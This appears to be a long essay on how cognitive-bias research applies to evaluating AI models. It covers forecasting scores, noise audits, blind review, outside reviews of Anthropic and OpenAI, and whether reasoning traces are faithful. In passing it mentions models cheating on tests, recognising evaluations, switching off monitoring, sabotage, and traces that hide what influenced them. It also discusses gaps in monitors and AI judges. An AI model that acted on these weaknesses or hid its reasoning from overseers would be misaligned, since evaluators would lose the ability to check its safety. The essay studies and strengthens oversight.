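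Johan Korteling, Jasmin Gerritsma and Alexander Toet (2021) reviewed whether such training lasts and transfers. They found only 12 adequate studies that followed people for at least two weeks, and only one of these tested transfer to a different kind of task. They concluded that there was too little evidence to expect training to improve decisions in real life. Longer courses have a somewhat better record. Soll and colleagues report that people who have studied statistics or economics are better at applying the principles of those fields, although lessons from a laboratory session tend to transfer less well after a few weeks.

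An evaluator can apply the lesson of the racing case without playing the game, by asking "Have I compared the results that fit my idea with the ones that don't?" For example, someone trying to find out what makes a model cheat needs to read transcripts where it didn't cheat as well as those where it did. The question helps against confirmation bias, but only with evidence the evaluator already has. If all the transcripts come from tests that the model recognised as tests, comparing them won't show how it behaves elsewhere.

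### Forecasts with a score

Evaluators cannot learn from any of these methods how much to trust their own confidence. They need a record of their forecasts and the outcomes to learn this. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

The best evidence that people can learn this comes from a forecasting tournament run by American intelligence in the early 2010s. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) recruited volunteers to forecast political events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. They randomly assigned some to a short course on probability, which included starting from how often similar events happen and averaging several estimates. The training made forecasts more accurate, and so did working in teams. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that over four years, trained volunteers had error scores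 6% to 11% better than untrained volunteers. The improvement was small, but it lasted for months and came from less than an hour of training. The volunteers were already quite well calibrated, which left less to improve.

The tournament used the Brier score, the measure on which Rahman and colleagues' judges did better after a debate:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)².

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability someone gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose an evaluator writes down, before anyone runs four tests, how likely the model is to fail each one:

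| Test | Forecast chance of failing | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a password secret | 10% | Passed | 0.01 |
| Does a coding task without cheating | 10% | Failed | 0.81 |
| Disagrees with a mistaken user | 30% | Passed | 0.09 |
| Ignores instructions hidden in a web page | 80% | Failed | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.95, so the Brier score is 0.95/4, or about 0.24. This is hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Most of the score comes from one confident mistake, on the coding task. If the evaluator had given that task a 30% chance of failing, the score would have been 0.16.

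The score also rewards honesty. If someone believes that the chance of a failure is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% and reports 20% to be on the safe side makes their expected score worse by 0.15², or 0.0225.

Four forecasts are far too few to judge anybody, because the score depends mostly on luck. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. If models fail only 5% of the tests, a person who always forecasts 5% will score about 0.05, which looks excellent but shows no ability to predict which tests a model will fail. Evaluators should therefore compare their score with the one they would have got by always forecasting the usual failure rate.

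Before a set of test runs begins, a judge can write down an answer to a question such as "What is the probability that this model will fail at least once in these 100 runs?" A record of these answers directly tests the illusion of validity, because it shows whether the judge has tended to be right when feeling sure. The record is much less useful for catastrophes, because they are so rare. If a disaster has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening and forecasts are scored by squared error, a forecast of 0.01% has an expected score only one hundred-millionth of a point better than a forecast of zero. A logarithmic score would give the forecast of zero an infinite penalty, but only after the disaster had happened.

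A good record on test results may not carry over to other judgements either. Soll and colleagues note that experts who are well calibrated in their own field, such as weather forecasters, are as badly calibrated as anyone else when the subject changes. Experts also may not start with an advantage. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) looked at forecasts of the results of 100 research projects, a task fairly similar to forecasting safety test results. Expertise in the field did not make people more accurate, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

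Feedback does not always cure overconfidence either. Chess players have public ratings based on every tournament game they play. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, 3,388 players with an average of almost 19 years of tournament experience put their ability, on average, 89 points above their ratings. A player 89 points stronger than an opponent would expect to score about 63% against them. Some younger players may have been improving faster than their ratings, but people can evidently know their record and still believe they are better than it suggests.

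Evaluators often have to estimate a rate rather than the chance of a single event, and people usually give too narrow a range for the true value. Soll and colleagues cite a survey in which finance chiefs gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's yearly return. The ranges contained the actual return only 33% of the time. Asking separately for a low, a middle and a high estimate makes ranges contain the true value about 20 percentage points more often, because people then think about what could make the answer unusually low or high. An evaluator could ask, "What misbehaviour rate do I think the true rate has only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding?", then do the same for a low rate, and only then give a best guess. Thinking about the high end separately might stop someone who has just heard a colleague say "about 1%" from settling on 0.5% to 2%.

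## Evaluation procedures that rely less on impressions

An evaluator who has learned to do premortems and score their own forecasts still has to remember to do so. Their organisation can instead change the task, for example by hiding facts that might sway evaluators, collecting their scores before they talk to each other, or using a formula to combine the evidence.

### Rules against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions, mostly those of clinical psychologists, with the results of simple formulas. The formulas used only part of the experts' information but were more accurate in almost every study. William Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 such comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and the experts did better in 8. When the two do equally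 well, the formula is still preferable because it is cheaper and always gives the same answer for the same case.

Kahneman and Klein don't conclude from this that experts are inept. The formulas were often wrong too, and most of these tasks had only weak cues, which people have trouble noticing and don't use consistently. Lewis Goldberg (1970) had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used no information that the clinician lacked, so its advantage must have come from consistency.

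Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for using a formula in place of a person:

- confidence that it includes the right variables
- an outcome that people can measure reliably
- a body of similar cases
- benefits that justify the cost
- little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete

A bank deciding on personal loans can meet all five conditions. A verdict that a new model won't cause a catastrophe meets hardly any of them, because there are no past catastrophes to fit a formula to, and each model differs from the last. But some smaller judgements that contribute to the verdict, such as whether a model answered a dangerous request, come in thousands of similar cases that people can label.

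Formulas can also work without data on outcomes. Robyn Dawes (1979) showed that giving every cue the same weight often predicts nearly as well as calculating the best weights. A safety team could therefore add up its scores, provided it knows whether a higher score on each test indicates more or less risk, which can be uncertain when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep supervising any formula they use, though they warn that automation bias makes this difficult. The two researchers agreed more easily on semi-formal methods such as the premortem, in which people follow a set procedure but still make the judgement themselves.

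### The army interview and its descendant

Kahneman designed a procedure of this kind at 21, when the Israeli army asked him to improve the interview that helped decide where recruits would serve. Interviewers had been chatting with each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes to form a general impression of how he would do, and these impressions turned out to be almost useless.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman recalls choosing six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and writing factual questions about each. Interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before asking about the next, which limited the halo effect. The army would then combine the scores. The interviewers were furious, and one complained, "You are turning us into robots!" As a compromise, Kahneman let them end each interview by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score.

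The army later compared the scores of several hundred recruits with their commanders' opinions. The sum of the six scores predicted these opinions much better than the old impressions had, though only moderately well. The score that interviewers gave with their eyes closed predicted the opinions as well as the sum did. The interviewers' intuition became useful once they gathered the facts in order before making an overall judgement.

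Later research on hiring supports the structured interview. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) estimate that ratings from structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2019) adapted the interview to large decisions, such as whether to buy a company. They called the result the mediating assessments protocol, because separate assessments come between the evidence and the verdict. It works roughly as follows:

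1. Before studying the evidence, the people in charge list the few questions that should decide the matter.
2. Different people answer each question, using facts and without knowing the other answers. Where they can, they compare the case with similar ones instead of calling it "good" or "poor".
3. Nobody gives an overall verdict until every assessment is finished, unless someone finds a fact that settles the matter by itself.
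4. The decision-makers discuss the assessments one at a time, then look at them all together and use their judgement.

Evaluators might separately assess how much harm an AI model could do, how often it acts without permission, how well its safeguards resist attack, and whether monitoring would catch it misbehaving. This makes it harder for an evaluator who likes the model to give it good marks for everything. It doesn't help if the assessments leave out an important question, as OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o left out sycophancy.

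Kahneman and his co-authors relied largely on the interview research and did not report a trial of the whole protocol. The evidence that the protocol would improve verdicts on AI models is therefore indirect.

### Scores before discussion

People in a meeting influence each other. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see other people's answers. The answers became more alike and the students more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

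Discussion can still be useful after evaluators have recorded their own scores. In an experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018), thousands of people in a theatre answered questions alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everybody's first answers. An evaluation team could similarly have everyone write down a score, discuss the differences and then score again in private.

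Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. If bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements,

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose a model misbehaves in 6% of tasks, and reviewers' estimates average 4% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The mean squared error is 2² (bias) + 3² (noise), or 13. Averaging the estimates of four independent reviewers divides the noise term by four, which reduces the error to 6.25. Adding more reviewers can't reduce it below 4 if they all share the same bias.

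An organisation can measure noise by running a noise audit, in which several people judge the same cases without consulting each other. Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in *Noise* (2021). Executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%, as when one underwriter sets a premium of $9,500 and another $16,700.

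Noise audits suit AI safety because they can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If one reviewer reads a set of transcripts and estimates a 2% chance of a serious problem, and another estimates 30%, at least one of them is badly wrong. Agreement is less informative, since colleagues with similar training may make the same mistake.

The tests are noisy too. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack on one model with slightly different, reasonable technical settings. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests. The figure fell to 47% when they removed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation).

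### Deciding in advance what will count

People who see a result before deciding what counts as a failure can adjust the standard to fit it. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on their main measure. From 2000, researchers had to register that measure in advance, and only 2 of 25 trials found a benefit. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

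A safety team can write down in advance which result would stop a release, but it also has to fix the test's settings. Given the results of the experiment by Beyer and colleagues, a team that had promised to stop if attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time could have passed or failed the same model by choosing a different setting.

A threshold also has to be precise enough for two people to agree on whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had updated since its previous Risk Report. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, such as learning that it measured the wrong thing. But it is safer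 to change it before anyone knows how the next model scores, and to publish the verdict under both the old and new thresholds.

Blind review removes information that might sway a reviewer. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) analysed 21 medical trials in which some assessors knew which patients had received the treatment and others didn't. Those who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. In a much smaller study, Itiel Dror and colleagues (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched years earlier, but said it was a notorious pair the FBI had matched by mistake. Four of the five changed their verdict.

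An evaluation team could hide the model's name, its developer and any automated grader's verdict from reviewers. Reviewers might still recognise the model by its style, and sometimes they need context. For example, a reviewer has to know what the user asked for to judge whether deleting a file was harmless. Reviewers can record one verdict before seeing the context and another afterwards, which shows how much the context changed their minds.

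### When structure doesn't help

Intelligence agencies have used structured methods for decades, with mixed results. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, devised by CIA veteran Richards Heuer. Analysts draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and mark where the two are inconsistent. They favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This should counter confirmation bias, because it makes people consider several explanations and look for evidence against each.

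Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the method reduced confirmation bias, but only in people without professional experience in analysis. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned the method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other analysts'.

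Mandel and colleagues had more success when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged several analysts' answers. This cut the average error by 61%.

Heuer's method may fail because people who follow it arrange the evidence but get no guidance on how much each piece should change their minds. A safety team that puts its tests and threats in a table could have the same problem. The results suggest that averaging independent judgements is more worthwhile than using an elaborate form, though they come from 50 analysts working on one artificial problem and aren't conclusive.

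### Safety cases and the search for reassurance

Safety cases are also structured, but they were criticised for inviting biased reasoning even before they were used in AI. The engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) argued that people who try to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

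Leveson drew on the Nimrod Review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case that engineers had finished for the Nimrod fleet the year before left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That assumption had reduced the work to a "tickbox" exercise. He also found that the independent adviser had signed off the work without reading the reports.

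One reply to Leveson is that people can build a safety case around attempts to refute it. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University call their version eliminative argumentation. For each claim, the writers list reasons it might be false, and their confidence may grow only as they rule these out. For example, the claim that a model won't sabotage its developer's code might be false because the model recognised the tests, because the testers never gave it a good opportunity, or because the automated grader can't spot subtle sabotage. Researchers need a different experiment to test each doubt, and any doubt that nobody has ruled out stays in the document for readers to see.

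This answers part of Leveson's objection. But if the same people choose the doubts and decide when they have dealt with them, they can pick easy ones. Somebody who would be glad to see the case fail should also add doubts to the list.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 has features of both approaches. It argues for eight main claims about misalignment, all of them reassuring, including that "threat modeling is sufficient". But it also lists ways the argument could be wrong and includes Claude's review of the assessment. That review may catch mistakes, but it isn't independent, since the assessment is about Claude models.

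### AI judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests how well AI models judge another model's answers when someone is attacking that model. The study ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and had an AI judge pick out the answers that seemed harmful. People then checked 6,642 of these answers and found only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. Four other AI judges assessed a balanced selection of the answers and did only slightly better than chance on average.

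The judges are more accurate in ordinary use than "coin flip" suggests, because the researchers checked only answers that one AI judge had already flagged. This left out all the plain refusals that any judge would get right. It also means the study can't show how much harm that judge missed. Newer judges may do better.

Some attacks make many attempts and count as successful if the judge flags any answer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts will produce about ten false flags. A weak judge can therefore make a safe model look dangerous. It can also be too lenient. In one earlier experiment that *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites, adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

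AI judges are still useful for sorting. People can check what a judge flags and read a random sample of what it doesn't flag. Only the second check can reveal what the judge misses.

### Outside reviewers

An outside reviewer has less reason than the developer to want a reassuring answer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the risk from misalignment was low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

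The difference between METR's and Anthropic's reasons is more informative than their agreement. Limited capabilities are reassuring only until the company trains a more capable model, but good safeguards might keep working. A reader who saw only the two verdicts would think METR had confirmed Anthropic's argument.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was also reassured that the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident, which was not part of the report's argument.

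Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, wants much deeper access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

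Both companies have since given independent evaluators access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still make them redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

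In November, OpenAI signed up four groups, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that they may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but also thinks it falls short of that promise.

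Giving evaluators more access to private data can leave the public with less to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the evaluators still had to rely on judgement, and readers have to trust that judgement.

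Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about safety are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators test their own hypotheses and publish as much of the evidence as they can, partly so that others can judge the evaluators.

Evaluators may also be too close to the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and has staff with strong social ties to AI companies, as METR itself disclosed. METR has published criticisms despite these ties, but it and Anthropic could still share assumptions that neither has thought to question. Reviewers with different backgrounds would help, though few people have both the expertise and enough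 distance from AI companies.

Even preparing for outside review can be useful. While gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found the hacking transcripts that its first search had missed.

### A worked case

A hypothetical company wants to release a model that manages customers' files and servers. Before any testing, the head of safety chooses the four questions suggested earlier: how much harm the model could do, how often it acts without permission, how well its safeguards resist attack, and whether monitoring would catch it. She also writes down the settings for every test and two rules for release. The company won't release the model if it takes unauthorised actions in more than an estimated 4 of every 1,000 tasks, or if it ever tries to switch off its monitoring. A colleague from another department signs and dates the page.

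The team then runs the model on 2,000 varied tasks. Someone who won't take part in the review adds 20 transcripts with planted failures, made by inserting older models' unauthorised actions into ordinary transcripts. Unlike in an auditing game, the faults are in the transcripts, not the model. The same person also removes the model's name and the AI judge's verdicts. Two reviewers read all 2,020 transcripts without talking to each other, while other people work on the remaining three questions.

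Between them, the reviewers flag 40 transcripts. Of these, 14 contain planted failures, 7 turn out to contain real ones, and 19 are harmless. The reviewers have caught 14 of the 20 planted failures, or 70%. If they also caught 70% of the real ones, the number of real failures is about

7 / 0.7 = 10,

so they probably missed three. Seven failures in 2,000 tasks would be 3.5 per 1,000, which is within the limit. Ten would be 5 per 1,000, which is over it.

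This estimate assumes that planted and real failures are equally easy to see. Planted ones may be more obvious, because somebody had to think of them. If the reviewers catch real failures only half as often, at a rate of 35%, there are about 20 real failures, of which they missed 13. The sample is also small. With 14 of 20 planted failures caught, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, which would mean between 8 and 15 real failures.

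The team can make another estimate by comparing the two reviewers. One found five of the real failures and the other found six, four of them the same, so together they found seven. If their chances of finding a failure were independent, the total would be about 5 × 6 / 4, or 7.5, which suggests that they missed hardly any. But two people with the same training often overlook the same things, which makes this estimate too low. The estimate from the planted failures doesn't have that weakness, because the team knows how many it planted.

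Before the team meets, its five members each write down their estimate of the chance that the model will seriously harm a customer within six months. Their answers are 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The member who wrote 30% had assessed the monitoring, and explains that it misses actions spread over several days. After the discussion they answer again in private, and the median rises from 5% to 10%. Nobody knows whether 10% is right, but the whole team now knows about a gap in the monitoring that might not have come up if they had voted by a show of hands.

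A manager then proposes counting only the seven failures that the reviewers found, because nobody can prove that the other three exist. The page signed before testing refers to the estimated rate, so the proposal is rejected. The company makes the model ask permission before risky actions and improves the monitoring. It then repeats the review with new tasks and new planted failures, because passing the old ones might show only that the team had fixed those cases. An outside reviewer receives the signed page, the scores and the transcripts, and writes a verdict before reading the company's.

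### Cost, delay and box-ticking

One person would need about 168 hours, or a month of full-time work, to read 2,020 transcripts at five minutes each, and the invented company needed two people. It also had to do much of the work twice. Delay hurts users if the model is safe, and a competitor may release a product developed with less care in the meantime. A company couldn't do all this for every small update.

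Writing down a threshold or collecting private scores takes a few minutes, so there is little excuse for skipping either, even for a minor release. A noise audit might be worth running once or twice a year. A full blind reading with planted failures might be worth doing when a model is much more capable than the previous one or will have much more freedom to act.

People may also follow the steps without doing the thinking, as they did with the Nimrod. This may also have happened with surgical checklists. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that after Ontario made its hospitals use surgical checklists, deaths across 101 hospitals went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance. The Ontario hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent,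 but many of the staff may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the list was meant to start.

An evaluation team can check whether reviewers are filling in the forms to match their first impressions by recording how often the procedure changes a decision. If it never does, either reviewers are doing this or their first impressions were always right. Planting failures for reviewers to find helps to tell which, because a reviewer who is only ticking boxes will miss most of them.

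## Where the comparison with a language model's fast and slow modes fails

Many language models can either answer a question at once or write out their reasoning first. People often call these modes System 1 and System 2, but they differ from the two human systems in ways that matter for safety, including in how a model produces text. An evaluator who accepts the comparison could trust a model's long answers more than its short ones, much as they would trust a reviewer who had read the transcripts over one who had only filled in a checklist.

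### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its z) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens).

A program picks the next token, usually at random according to the model's probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

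Kahneman's example of a System 2 task was 17 × 258. A model that has to answer at once must produce the first digits of 4,386 in a single run, and in a standard design each run has a fixed number of computational steps. If the model first writes that 17 × 200 is 3,400 and 17 × 58 is 986, it only has to add the two numbers, because what it has written becomes part of its input. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) suggests that long reasoning may help in a similar way, because the model approaches the answer in smaller steps and each step makes the correct answer more likely.

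Early models wrote such steps mainly when users asked for them. Developers now train models to write them by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with its o1 models. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's first convincing results with this method to mid-2023. In a typical version, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. This rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached them.

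Users and developers can control how long a model reasons in several ways. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used instructions ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and a maximum number of tokens. OpenAI's o-series models had low, medium and high settings but no way to turn reasoning off. With some open models, the researchers inserted an empty block of reasoning, and the model continued as though it had finished reasoning. Without a limit, the model stops reasoning when it produces the token that closes the block, which it generates in the same way as any other token.

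De Neys found it hard to explain what makes a person start deliberating, whereas a model may run in its slow mode because a customer chose the more expensive setting.

### How the labels changed their meaning

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio popularised the comparison in a 2019 lecture, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". He argued that neural networks were good at fast, intuitive tasks such as recognising images, and that researchers should work on slower reasoning about unfamiliar situations. *ThinkSum* (2022) credits him and Anirudh Goyal with associating System 2 with a small number of concepts that people can put into words.

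Grady Booch and colleagues used Kahneman's account as a model for building machines in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020). Other researchers matched System 1 with neural networks and System 2 with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the similarity "striking". In proposals based on this match, the two systems were different kinds of machinery that engineers would have to connect.

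By 2025 people were using the labels System 1 and System 2 for two ways of running one network. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) treats ordinary language models as System 1 and describes reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as "closely mimicking the deliberate reasoning of System 2". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the labels for direct and step-by-step answers, but adds that language models "are not even close to being human". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the familiar table of each system's features but reports that Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul, like Melnikoff and Bargh, doubted that these features go together.

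The best early evidence for the comparison came from puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested OpenAI's models on a set of them in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), which they updated and published in a journal in 2023. As the models grew larger, they at first gave more of the tempting wrong answers that people give, but the ChatGPT models mostly avoided them. These models often wrote out the calculation, which Hagendorff and colleagues compared to a person using a notepad.

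But the ChatGPT models also stayed accurate when the researchers prevented them from writing out any steps, so accuracy on the puzzles no longer distinguished the fast mode from the slow one. The models' accuracy could come from better intuitions, which some people also develop, or from the many similar puzzles in their training text.

Those models are now old, and fast answers have kept improving. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models can do more without written reasoning as their perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict text) falls. Booch and colleagues noted that people, similarly, can learn to do by intuition what once took deliberate effort. For an evaluator, the trend in models means that a task that needed written reasoning in last year's model may not need it in this year's.

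### One network and no known supervisor

In Kahneman's account, System 2 can approve or overrule what System 1 suggests. Researchers know of no separate part of a language model that approves or rejects its first answer. When a model writes "Wait, let me check that" and then corrects a real mistake, it looks like System 2 overruling System 1, but the same network produced both the mistake and the check, one token at a time.

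Some designers have wanted to add a way for a model to monitor its own thinking. A second paper called *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021), subtitled "The Role of Metacognition", treats such monitoring as essential to Kahneman's scheme. Developers can also have one model check another's work, but this is more like asking a colleague than thinking again.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied whether reasoning changes a model's decision to refuse or answer a request. They gave four open models thousands of harmful and harmless requests and trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy whether the model would eventually refuse, where guessing would score 50%. A similar classifier given only the token itself did little better than guessing.

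Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off partway and had the model produce eight final answers from that point. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the eight answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse.

In 15% to 34% of traces, the reasoning contained what looked like a change of mind, with sentences in favour of refusing followed by sentences in favour of answering, or the reverse. To test whether these changes affected the final answer, the researchers generated 100 answers from just before each change and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the changes made no statistically significant difference. The rest nearly always pushed the answer in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation seems to occur in these models, but rarely.

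A model's early decision can still be a good one, because many requests are obviously harmful or obviously fine. People often settle on an answer early too. In Bago and De Neys's experiments, nearly nine out of ten answers to the conflict problems stayed the same after people had taken time to think. The models that Ri and colleagues tested were also fairly small, and the experiment covered only refusals. On hard mathematics problems, written steps clearly do change answers. Still, Ri and colleagues' results show that a model can write pages of deliberation after its decision is already close to settled.

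### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Long reasoning usually helps on difficult problems, but Gema and colleagues built several tasks on which it lowered accuracy. In one, a model read that someone had an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant probabilities. It then had to say how many fruits there were, and the answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When DeepSeek R1 set its own reasoning length and the question contained five distractions, its accuracy fell from about 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest.

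Another set of questions imitated famous puzzles. One mentioned a room of people and the chance that two of them shared a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and started on a complicated solution. The first answer that comes to mind was correct here, and further work could lead to a mistake. This is the opposite of the bat-and-ball problem, where the first answer is wrong and a little work corrects it.

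Longer reasoning can also lead a model to rely on worse evidence. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades without reasoning, it relied mainly on how long they studied, the best predictor in the data. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing the model examples of students with their real grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find failures, and longer reasoning did no harm on the ordinary arithmetic tests they tried. Some of their comparisons also rank five answers to the same question by length. A model may write more because it has already made a mistake, so the extra length may not be the cause. When the researchers set the length, the harm was often smaller and less consistent, although Claude Opus 4 still got worse at counting fruit.

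People can also do worse by thinking more, as the family doctors did when they had to read a list of features before diagnosing a skin disease, so this failure doesn't distinguish models from people. Still, because of it, an evaluator can't assume that the slower of two answers is better.

### "I'm 95% sure"

A person who claims to be 95% sure is reporting a feeling, but when a model writes the same thing, the number is more generated text, and researchers have to find out what, if anything, it corresponds to.

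A model also assigns each possible answer a probability, which users may never see. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared these probabilities with the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Training the model to be an assistant made it more useful but increased the average gap from less than one percentage point to about seven, making the probabilities less reliable.

Miao Xiong and colleagues (2023) asked several models to state their confidence. The models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, and were overconfident. Xiong and colleagues suggested that the models might be imitating the way people talk about confidence. Newer models may do better, and developers can train a model to give more accurate figures.

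An evaluator can check a model's stated confidence as they would a forecaster's, by recording the confidence it gave and how often it was right. A firm tone can't replace this check. A hesitant tone doesn't show that the model has noticed a conflict between two answers, although a drop in a person's confidence often does.

### Whether the trace describes the real reasons

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they look for inconsistencies. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one sign of unfaithfulness, in which a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument for each. It finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful than other models, but not completely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes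 another approach, in which researchers shorten a trace, reword it or insert a mistake to see how the answer depends on it.

Anthropic's "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" (2025) tested whether models mention a hint in their reasoning when they use it. Yanda Chen and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. A model that switched to the suggested answer when given the hint must have been influenced by it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that included it, so a longer trace was not a sign of more honest reasoning.

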